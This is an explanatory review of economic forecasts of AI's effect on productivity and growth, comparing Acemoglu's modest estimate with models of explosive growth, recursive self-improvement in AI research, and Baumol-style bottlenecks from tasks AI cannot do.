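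The studies reviewed are compatible with both Acemoglu's figure and one almost 18 times as large. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call the median estimate a lower bound because it omits the possibility that AI will help produce new ideas.

The OECD economists start from evidence similar to Acemoglu's on exposure to AI and savings in individual tasks. They then estimate how widely firms will adopt AI, whereas Acemoglu asks which tasks would be profitable to automate. Their estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year adds up to 2.5 to 6% over a decade. To produce those gains, AI would have to affect 17 to 43% of the economy at Acemoglu's cost saving, or 8 to 21% at a saving of 30%.

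They also model industries separately and track what each buys from the others. If AI makes legal work cheaper, a car manufacturer that pays lawyers has lower costs too. Karger and colleagues note that industries with little use for AI can limit the total gain in this model. The gains therefore depend on a country's mix of industries, and Filippucci and colleagues estimate that they are up to 50% smaller in other G7 economies than in the United States.

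Arnon's estimate is closer to Acemoglu's. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended*, Arnon treats 40% of labour income as exposed to automation and assumes that the same share of GDP is exposed. If Acemoglu had started from 40% and changed nothing else, his result would have doubled to 1.3%. Arnon's is 1.5% by 2035, so the difference in exposure could explain most of the gap between them. Arnon's model also differs in other ways, such as how the gains build up year by year.

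Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year covers the ten years after AI comes into wide use. Acemoglu's forecast covers the next ten years and excludes most of the exposed work because he expects that firms will not find it profitable to automate in that time. The two forecasts therefore differ partly because they cover different periods. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in a policy brief for the European finance network SUERF, attribute the wide range of published forecasts to differences in models and assumptions.

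Another source of evidence is AI companies' records of what people ask the models to do. Unlike exposure ratings, which are judgements about what AI could do, these records show which tasks people use it for. But an estimate based on them has to allow for failure. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, an apparent saving of 80%. If half of the AI's answers are unusable, the user spends the 12 minutes every time and also has to do the whole task by hand half the time. The task then takes 42 minutes on average, a saving of 30%. Usage records also contain few of the tasks for which people have already found AI useless, so savings calculated from them will not hold for work in general.

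Haskel projects AI's contribution from recent trends in investment in software, research and other intangible assets, and from how much that investment has added to growth, rather than from ratings of tasks. For Europe, the same method gives only about 0.3 percentage points a year, according to MS2Discovery. These estimates could be wrong if firms are spending too much on AI, or if AI turns out to be more productive than earlier software. But investment trends do not go out of date in the same way as exposure scores.

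### How exposure scores age

Eloundou and colleagues' ratings date from the time of GPT-4, and the experiments that supply the cost savings used older systems. The writers in Noy and Zhang's study had ChatGPT-3.5, and Copilot at the time ran on a descendant of GPT-3. The writing tasks took 20 to 30 minutes. A model that can complete longer pieces of work would affect more tasks and save more on each. These increases multiply, so doubling both the affected share and the saving would make the gain in TFP four times as large.

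The ratings covered what models like GPT-4 could do with further software that developers were expected to build around them, so Acemoglu's 20% already includes some later progress. He left out a broader measure by Eloundou and colleagues of what such systems might eventually do, because he considered it too speculative for a ten-year forecast. That judgement becomes harder to defend with each new generation of models.

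Exposure ratings can also overstate what AI does at work because they are based on short written descriptions of tasks. A description such as "maintain equipment records" does not show whether the records are complete or who is liable for a mistake. According to AI Frontiers, businesses still hesitate to use AI systems throughout their operations, even though the systems pass medical licensing and bar exams. New ratings would probably raise the exposed share, but they would not show how much of it firms will find profitable.

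### New tasks and later gains

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Acemoglu's own four channels to explain why his estimate is so much lower than those of other economists. One reason is that he gives no value to new tasks and products, although he acknowledges that they were important for electricity and the internet. In his framework, new tasks also include better ways of organising production, so leaving them out excludes much of what made earlier technologies valuable.

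Acemoglu gives three reasons for leaving new tasks out of his estimate. They are much harder to measure, and the studies of exposure do not cover them. He also thinks the AI industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, rather than on tools that give electricians, nurses or teachers reliable information. Finally, he believes the more beneficial uses may require new institutions and regulations. The difficulty of measurement makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it does not make zero the best guess. His other two reasons support a low estimate, but they are predictions about companies and governments, and the formula cannot test them.

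He also warns that some new tasks will be harmful, such as making deepfakes or manipulative advertisements. He estimates, in a calculation he calls very speculative, that these tasks add 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. GDP can rise while welfare falls because harmful products that people pay for still count towards it. Including these tasks would therefore raise a GDP forecast, and the 2% is larger than any of his main estimates of the GDP gain.

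Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effect on scientific research because he considers large advances of that kind unlikely within ten years. His ten-year window excludes exposed tasks that become profitable to automate later. If all exposed tasks were eventually automated at the same cost saving, the total gain in TFP would be 2.9%, or about 0.14 percentage points a year over 20 years. A longer window does little to raise the growth rate unless AI also becomes able to do more tasks or saves more on each.

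### Large changes

Hulten's formula is accurate only for small changes, and the size of the error depends on the elasticity of substitution. This number measures how easily one task can replace another, and below one, each task is hard to do without. In his calculations of AI's effect on wages, Acemoglu uses 0.5. If *s* is the affected share of GDP and *π* the average cost saving, the exact gain in TFP with an elasticity of 0.5 is

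1 / (1 − *s* + *s*√(1 − *π*))² − 1

With Acemoglu's inputs this gives 0.69%, close to the simple formula's 0.66%, so the approximation is not why his estimate is small. The simple formula does understate large gains. A 20% share with a 30% saving gives 6.9% instead of 6%, and a 40% share with a 40% saving gives 21% instead of 16%. Even in the last case, the correction only raises TFP growth from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year.

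The difference is much larger when the amount of capital can change, as it would if firms could build AI workers in large numbers. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations with GATE, a model of the world economy from the research institute Epoch AI. In its standard version, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Hulten's formula, with a 30% share and Acemoglu's saving of 14.4%, gives a total gain of 4.3% over a decade. Growth is faster in GATE because, in addition to the savings on existing work, the economy keeps adding AI workers and its effective labour force grows rapidly.

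Potlogea and Ho do not take the model's exact numbers literally, and they consider its estimate of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also tried versions with less investment in AI and with workers unable to move from automated tasks to others. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks. The standard version implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Actual investment was far lower, and Potlogea and Ho say they do not entirely understand why.

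## The assumption that the economy keeps its present structure

Firms in GATE can add workers by building AI, whereas in Acemoglu's calculation the size of the workforce still depends on births, ageing and migration. His forecast therefore makes a normal-world assumption, the often unstated premise that the economy keeps its present structure.

The structural assumptions that matter most for growth are that human labour stays scarce and hard to replace, that new ideas keep coming from human researchers, and that institutions, ownership and politics continue much as they are. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that economists developed their standard frameworks when labour and expertise were scarce. Ruan attributes the wide range of AI forecasts partly to different assumptions about whether innovation responds to AI.

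Some sceptical forecasters state the assumption about labour openly. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics expects in its baseline that AI will "primarily augment labour" and will not cause a lasting rise in unemployment. It also publishes a scenario in which AI raises both GDP and unemployment. Acemoglu's model allows machines to take over tasks, but his inputs limit the affected work to 4.6% of the economy within ten years. Official forecasters mostly extend past trends, so labour stays scarce in their projections without any explicit decision about it.

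Acemoglu says plainly that his estimates leave out AI's effect on new ideas, as do Aghion and Bunel. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) observe that many studies do the same. One reason is that economists understand production better than research. Another is that machines have historically replaced low-skilled work. That history may no longer be a good guide, since Eloundou and colleagues rated "scientists and researchers" the most exposed of 11 job groups. Benjamin Jones (2025), also a sceptic, does model research directly, using the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold progress back.

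Forecasters usually assume that institutions will stay much as they are. Sceptical forecasts describe a world that governments manage with "incremental policy tweaks", in AI Frontiers' words, and CBO's projections assume by design that current laws stay in force. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues cited political obstacles (trade tensions, falling immigration and limits on building data centres) as reasons why even highly capable AI might raise growth slowly. These are all features of the present economy, and the respondents expected them to persist.

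### If machines could replace workers

Economists model output as a function of capital and labour, which today are hard to substitute for each other. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains a lot from its tenth van and little from its twentieth. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at most one. Firms can build more machines but not more workers, so the shortage of labour eventually limits output. Rich countries have kept growing because technology makes each worker about 2% more productive each year.

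Suppose instead that machines, including software, could do all the work people do. Output would then be proportional to the stock of machines. Each year the economy would add the part of its output that it saves and lose the machines that wear out, so that

growth rate = saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

The capital-output ratio is the value of all machines, buildings and software divided by a year's output. If the ratio is 3 and depreciation is 5% a year, the economy grows by about 3.3% a year with a saving rate of 25% and about 11.7% with a saving rate of 50%.

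The 3.3% rate is close to the 3% at which US GDP has grown since 1947. In a steadily growing economy, capital and output grow at the same rate, so inputs close to today's values give growth close to today's. Replacing labour does not by itself make growth explosive, but it changes the effect of saving more or building cheaper machines. At present, a higher saving rate keeps raising output only until there are too few workers to use the extra equipment. Without that limit, it would raise the growth rate permanently.

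| Saving rate | Capital-output ratio | Depreciation | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3 | 5% | 11.7% |
| 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 25% | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 5% | about 31% |

Explosive growth at an ordinary saving rate therefore requires very cheap machines. In the last row, 70 cents' worth of capital produces a dollar of output every year. The fourth row shows the effect of machines wearing out quickly, as computers do.

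Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth from similar reasoning because they put the cost of an AI worker at only about $15,000. US output per worker is about $175,000 a year, so an AI system that did the same work would pay for itself within a few months. In their model, growth before depreciation would be about a fifth as fast if the AI worker cost ten times as much, so much of the disagreement about full automation is about the price of the machines.

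Technology could also raise growth over time. If each machine's output rose by 2% a year, growth in the first row would climb from 3.3% to about 7.4% after 20 years and 11.7% after 35.

### Land, new tasks and diminishing returns

Land and natural resources would remain scarce even if labour did not. Trammell and Korinek say that the owners of these resources receive less than 5% of income. If people can produce more of every other input, growth settles at the rate of TFP growth divided by the scarce inputs' share of income. If TFP grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is 1.5% when labour is the scarce input and receives two thirds of income, but 20% when land is the scarce input and receives 5%.

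But the economy would take generations to reach that rate. Starting from the first row of the table, growth would be about 4% in the first year, 5.5% after 20 years and a little under 8% after 50. A forecaster could accept Trammell and Korinek's model and still predict only a modest acceleration over the next decade, unless automation also made machines much cheaper relative to what they produce.

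The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises such models for depending on "knife edge conditions". Machines alone can sustain endless growth only if doubling them exactly doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually fades unless technology improves. The objection holds in the very long run, but a small shortfall takes decades to matter, as the example with land shows.

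The essay also argues that rich countries owe their wealth mainly to technology and institutions. As evidence, it notes that migrants from poor countries close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive. This suggests that accumulated inputs alone don't explain national wealth. But AI workers in the United States would benefit from the same technology and institutions, so the evidence doesn't show that adding many of them would fail to raise output.

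The assumption about labour has better historical support. Technology has created new tasks for people as machines took over old ones. Trammell and Korinek accept this, and warn that measuring automation against today's list of tasks makes full automation look closer than it is. But they argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and that a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too.

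They also argue that machines able to do all human work could replace people without becoming cheaper. If wages keep rising, firms will eventually find the machines profitable at any fixed cost. This is a reason to expect the change at some point, but not by any particular date.

### Ideas getting harder to find

Most of the growth in output per person at the technological frontier comes from new ideas, which have taken increasing effort to find. A 2020 study by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that US research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort over the same period to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

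Growth theorists describe this with the equation

growth rate of technology ∝ *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

where *L* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *λ* measures how much more research speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

In the long run, technology grows at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and co-authors estimate *λ*/*β* at about one third. Research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, and a third of that is 1.8%, close to the long-run growth of US output per person.

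If AI could do the research, the supply of researchers would grow with the economy instead of the population. Better technology would raise output, which would pay for more automated researchers, and they would improve technology further. Growth would accelerate if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the returns to extra research outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

Suppose *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3, which gives the estimated ratio of one third. When technology doubles, research effort also doubles, but ideas become eight times harder to find, so technology grows at a quarter of its previous rate. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not sustain even constant growth without a growing population.

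The condition is easier to meet if machines also do much of the ordinary work, because each improvement in technology then leads to more investment. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 applies to this case.

The ratio could also be higher for AI than for human researchers. As research has expanded, it has probably drawn in less able people, whereas an AI company can run many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the ratio is three fifths once this effect is removed. They also report a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for software. The last two figures rest on the assumption that neither field benefited from advances elsewhere, so they may be too high.

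Even if the loop fails, automation could produce a temporary surge in research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the brain's abilities and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months.

But ten million extra researchers may not be ten million times as useful as one. Standard models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell calls this implausible because a problem can be divided into only so many useful parts at once. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

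### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The feedback loop is most likely to appear first in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better at AI research, and how the larger workforce then builds better systems. Limits on data or on computing power for experiments could slow the loop.

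Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, consider two kinds of feedback across the whole economy. Technological feedback occurs because advances in one research field help others, and economic feedback occurs because higher output pays for more research. In the interview *Will AI transform economic growth?*, Korinek, a co-author of the paper, names software, hardware and general technology as the fields that reinforce each other. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

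Their simulation combines full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors, and reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output in a finite time, within six years. Trammell and Korinek, in an earlier edition of their review, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), expect limits such as land or energy to keep a real economy from reaching that point. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research and does not estimate how close AI is to achieving it.

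*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether today's AI is strong enough for the self-improvement loop to sustain itself without extra people or computing power. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. In the paper's data, algorithms become 1% more efficient for each 1% of extra research effort, and a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by more than 1%, so a full point must increase it by more than about 15%.

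They estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. An increase of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same arithmetic is only 2 to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points can obscure a recent rise. If the last six points had tripled productivity, each would have raised it by about 20%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to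 be strengthening.

The two papers' results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI already does all software research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI helps human researchers now. Cunningham and colleagues also leave economic feedback out of their calculation because they expect it to work more slowly.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. An acceleration requires both to improve. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computers have to cover more work. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks people still have to do hold research back.

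Tadepalli estimates the return to research for each kind of progress. This return must exceed 1 for progress to become self-sustaining. His estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. That percentage reflects uncertainty about the inputs to one model, which leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. Tadepalli says better data on efficiency would be the most valuable step, because existing estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten.

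A self-sustaining loop in AI research would not necessarily speed up GDP either. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics, and slow progress in messier fields. AI could become far better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most jobs.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu make three arguments for explosive growth. The most general is that AI would restore the feedback between output and the number of workers and researchers. Everyone can use a new idea at once, so doubling the inputs while also improving ideas more than doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument relatively strong evidence because such models also explain much of past growth.

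Their next argument is that the number of AI workers could grow very fast through investment alone, without new ideas, as in the calculation based on a $15,000 worker. Delays of a few years in building the AI workers would lower growth only slightly.

The remaining argument is that if AI took over most work within a short period, output could rise enough to make growth explosive for a time, even if it later slowed. A tenfold rise in output over a decade, for example, requires growth of about 26% a year. This would be an enormous level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output and not a lasting rise in its growth rate.

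Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at roughly even, but they warn against high confidence in that estimate. They find several counterarguments credible and are applying economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. They are unsure how governments will regulate AI, how far shortages of land and energy will limit production, and how quickly automation will spread. They also report that Davidson's 2021 study estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

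Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. They consider it a robust result that automating production would greatly raise growth, but are less sure about the effect of automating research. They acknowledge that the economic data show no sign of such a change, but they would expect little warning in those data if the acceleration started in research. The lack of signs is therefore weak evidence against a sudden acceleration, and measurements of AI's contribution to research are a better test.

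Potlogea and Ho argue that anyone who puts the chance of growth above 30% a year this century at less than 1% or more than 99% is probably miscalibrated. Most published sceptical estimates are compatible with this view, because they cover only about ten years and do not assume that machines can replace workers. Economists contradict it when they treat those estimates as evidence that explosive growth is impossible.

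### Regulation, conflict and competition

The models of explosive growth also assume that parts of the present economic order survive, with investors keeping their property, governments letting firms replace workers, and the owners of machines reinvesting the proceeds. Yet in most of Trammell and Korinek's scenarios, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Owners of capital tend to save more than wage earners, so this shift could speed up growth, but it would also give most voters a strong reason to demand taxes or restrictions. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may already expect such measures, which could help explain why they spend far less on AI than would be optimal in the GATE model.

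Public resistance is already slowing data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. Even minor restrictions on releasing AI models would reduce the revenue that pays for the next generation. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the Trump administration, which had favoured a hands-off approach, introduced new policies in response to Anthropic's Mythos model.

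Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could permanently prevent explosive growth. Governments would probably have to coordinate worldwide for a long time and control many separate developers, while the cost of training AI kept falling. Any country that relaxed its rules could gain a large economic advantage. Cunningham and colleagues add that a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between states, which gives governments a reason to develop AI quickly.

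The fear of falling behind could also lead to conflict. A government might block its rival's access to chips, and a war would destroy factories and interrupt the trade that supplies them. Rivalry between states could therefore speed up AI research while slowing the growth of the world economy.

Competition pushes firms to adopt AI before their rivals do, but it can also discourage research. A firm pays for research in the hope of profiting until someone else develops a better product. If AI shortens that period, the expected profit falls and firms may invest less. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. Governments could offset the effect by funding more research.

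The argument that regulation needs global coordination applies to world growth over a century. National rules could slow US growth even if other countries went ahead, and a ten-year delay would keep AI's effect out of a ten-year forecast. Political obstacles are therefore a stronger reason for modest forecasts to 2035 than for ruling out explosive growth by 2100.

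## How tasks that AI cannot do limit total output

Even if AI becomes very good at a large share of work, and governments let firms use it freely, total output might still grow slowly. The economy also needs the work that AI cannot do. Economists call a necessary task that improves slowly a bottleneck, or weak link. (People also use the word for shortages of energy and chips, but those mainly delay the use of AI.)

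### Baumol's cost disease

The argument builds on an observation by the economist William Baumol. When an industry becomes more productive, its products get cheaper. If people then buy only a little more of them, the industry's share of total spending falls, and its later improvements add less to overall growth. Slower industries have to raise wages to keep their staff, so their prices rise and they take a growing share of spending. Eventually, the growth of the whole economy depends mostly on how fast these slower industries improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

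Understanding AI uses clothing as an example. In the nineteenth century, the average family had only one or two changes of clothes per person, so as prices fell, people bought more and the textile industry grew quickly. By the middle of the twentieth century, most Americans had full closets, so further price cuts left them with more money for health care, education and recreation, which need a lot of labour.

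Farming's share of employment shrank in the same way, though farms produce more food than ever. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026).

Computing is a closer precedent for AI. Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the share of US private business income that pays for information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. Firms use far more computing power, but its price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

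By Hulten's theorem, computers that improve by 20% a year add 0.86 percentage points to overall productivity growth when their share is 4.3%, but only 0.6 points when it is 3%. In his review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones wrote more generally that as technologies improve, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do".

### What happens when AI makes tasks free

Economists describe bottlenecks with the formula

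Y = (Σ *aᵢYᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y* is total output, *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and *aᵢ* is the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is below 1, every task is essential. When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / Σ(*aᵢ*/*Yᵢ*)

This is a kind of average that depends mostly on the smallest numbers. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, people do the rest, and the amount done of each task starts at 1. The table shows what happens as AI gets better at its half while the human half stays the same.

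| Amount of each AI task | Total output | Share of spending on AI tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Raising the output of AI tasks from 1 to 10 increases total output by 82%, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only another 9%. The last column shows Baumol's cost disease, with almost all spending going to human tasks once AI tasks are abundant.

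Making half of all tasks free therefore only doubles output. If AI made 90% of them free, output would rise tenfold.

The effect on growth depends on how long the rise in output takes. A doubling adds 7.2% a year if it happens over ten years and 2.8% a year over twenty-five. A tenfold rise adds about 26% a year over ten years and almost 10% over twenty-five. Bottlenecks limit how much AI can raise the level of output, but they do not rule out several extra percentage points of growth a year for a decade or two. According to Understanding AI, Davidson told Benjamin Jones that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth, but he still thinks a period of explosive growth could come first.

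Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to parts of today's economy. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If AI could do all of that work in unlimited amounts, GDP would rise by only about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with the 0.3 they prefer. They also consider unlimited automation of half of all paid labour, roughly the work someone could do remotely on a computer. That work accounts for a third of GDP, and automating it would raise GDP by just under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3 and by half with 0.5.

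### From theory to the record of past automation

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this reasoning into the debate about AI in a 2019 study. In their model, as Charles Jones and Tonetti describe it, the productivity of machines and people at each task stays constant, and the share of tasks that machines do rises over time. Automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks, so there is less capital for each one, and concentrates workers on fewer tasks, so each of those gets more labour. Tasks that are hard to improve can hold growth back even when most others are automated, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research.

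That model does not show how strong the bottlenecks have been in practice. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, tried to estimate this from US data since 1950. They assume that either a machine or a person can do any given task, and that firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. Their model allows machines and people to improve at different rates on each task.

To fit the model, they needed the share of tasks that firms had automated in each decade, which official statistics do not record. Rather than hire research assistants to search the literature, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do. They then asked it what percentage of each task machines were doing at different dates. By this measure, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81%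 in 2023. Each year firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

They also had to assume which tasks firms automate first, and chose those that take people a lot of time, reasoning that work that is hard for humans, such as complex arithmetic, is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

Their results suggest that people have barely improved at individual tasks. They point out that a graduate today is probably not much better than a graduate of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer. In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and in the computer industry at least 9.5 points faster.

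Replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later because the machine improves, whereas the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth after 1950 if firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that their share of income would have fallen almost to zero.

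Jones and Tonetti call their measure of automation "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, removing the evidence for a large gap. The paper is an early draft, and they plan to repeat the ChatGPT exercise many times to measure its error. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk they gave a month before the draft, gives automation's share of past growth as only "around half". The draft's estimates for single industries, which start in 1987, range from 20% for computers to 57% for motor vehicles.

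### How quickly growth speeds up in their simulations

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate the economy from 2020 onward. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas. These ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti call this feedback a flywheel, and in the simulation it makes growth accelerate for at least fifty years.

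In one version, machines keep improving at the average rate for private business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth, or an extra 0.3 percentage points a year. That is within the OECD's 2024 range for AI's effect on TFP.

In the other version, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, though no real economy could reach that point. Under a simple formula that ignores the changing mix of tasks, this would happen about 23 years after the start. It takes about 40 years in the simulation because firms need time to automate the last tasks.

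The dates in the faster version are already questionable, since it starts with 4.2% growth in 2020 and actual US growth has stayed much closer to 2%. An economy that begins such a transition later would reach 10% growth later. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

They also consider three paths for the last human tasks: machines take over all of them by some date, never take over the last 3%, or reduce the human share towards zero without ever reaching it. In the long run, growth explodes if machines take over everything, but if 3% of tasks stay human, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the slower version, however, all three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Someone forecasting growth to 2035 does not need to know whether a machine will ever be able to calm a patient with dementia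 at night or run a kindergarten class, two of the paper's examples of work that may stay human.

### How easily one task can replace another

All these results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, so the next table repeats the calculation for three elasticities. It also shows what happens if the people whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks.

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
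|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | about 2,150 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI does half of tasks for free, moving workers to the remaining tasks gives each one twice as much labour, so output rises fourfold instead of doubling. This matches the earlier formula for large cost savings, which lets labour move. If AI does 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much labour and output rises a hundredfold. This is a strong argument against the claim that AI could only double output or raise it tenfold. But it assumes that an accountant can become a nurse or an electrician without losing any productivity, and retraining on that scale could take years. The argument does not apply to the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, which already let workers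 move.

Nobody can directly measure the elasticity of substitution between all the tasks in an economy, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. A review of many such studies by Gechert and co-authors supports an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval found 0.5 to 0.7, and Young found 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits, because when machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do and also hand over new tasks. The estimates include both responses, so substitution between a fixed set of tasks must be harder.

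The falling income share of computers also suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. If it did, firms would have spent a rising share of their budgets on it as it got cheaper. In the model, computing's income share falls as machines get cheaper and rises as they take over new tasks. A sustained rise could therefore be an early sign that AI was taking over tasks faster than its price was falling.

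One of the paper's checks also points to a low elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.5, the data would imply that people have been getting worse at their tasks by at least 0.9% a year, unless other influences on productivity were falling. Either the true elasticity is below 0.5 or automation has been slower than ChatGPT estimated.

Substitution may still be easier over several decades than these studies suggest. Firms can redesign a product so that it no longer needs a scarce kind of labour, and customers can change what they buy. Shops, for example, install self-checkout machines when wages rise, even though the machines cannot do everything a cashier does. Ege Erdil told Understanding AI that growth could be explosive even if machines could not do some tasks. As the table suggests, easier substitution could greatly increase the effect on output. If the long-run elasticity were 0.7, AI that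 did half of all tasks could raise output tenfold once workers had moved to the other half.

### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

Another reply is that machines may eventually take over the remaining tasks too, as Trammell and Korinek expect. Jones, in his essay on AI and the economic future, thinks growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He notes that computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he adds that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive.

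The speed of automation can be turned into a growth rate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if labour's share of income is steady and people do not improve at individual tasks,

growth of output per worker ≈ *x* / (1 − σ)

where *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. With an elasticity of 0.3 and the historical 1.7%, output per worker grows by about 2.4% a year, close to the long-run US rate. Growth of 5% would require firms to automate about 3.4% of the remaining tasks each year, twice the historical rate. Growth of 30% would require about 17%, ten times the historical rate, every year for as long as the boom lasted.

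This makes 5% growth look less remote than the historical record suggests, since the estimates for software and computers, 3.2% and 4.2% a year, are already around the necessary pace. But these are single industries, and among the easiest to automate. The whole economy would have to match that pace, including hospitals, building sites and schools.

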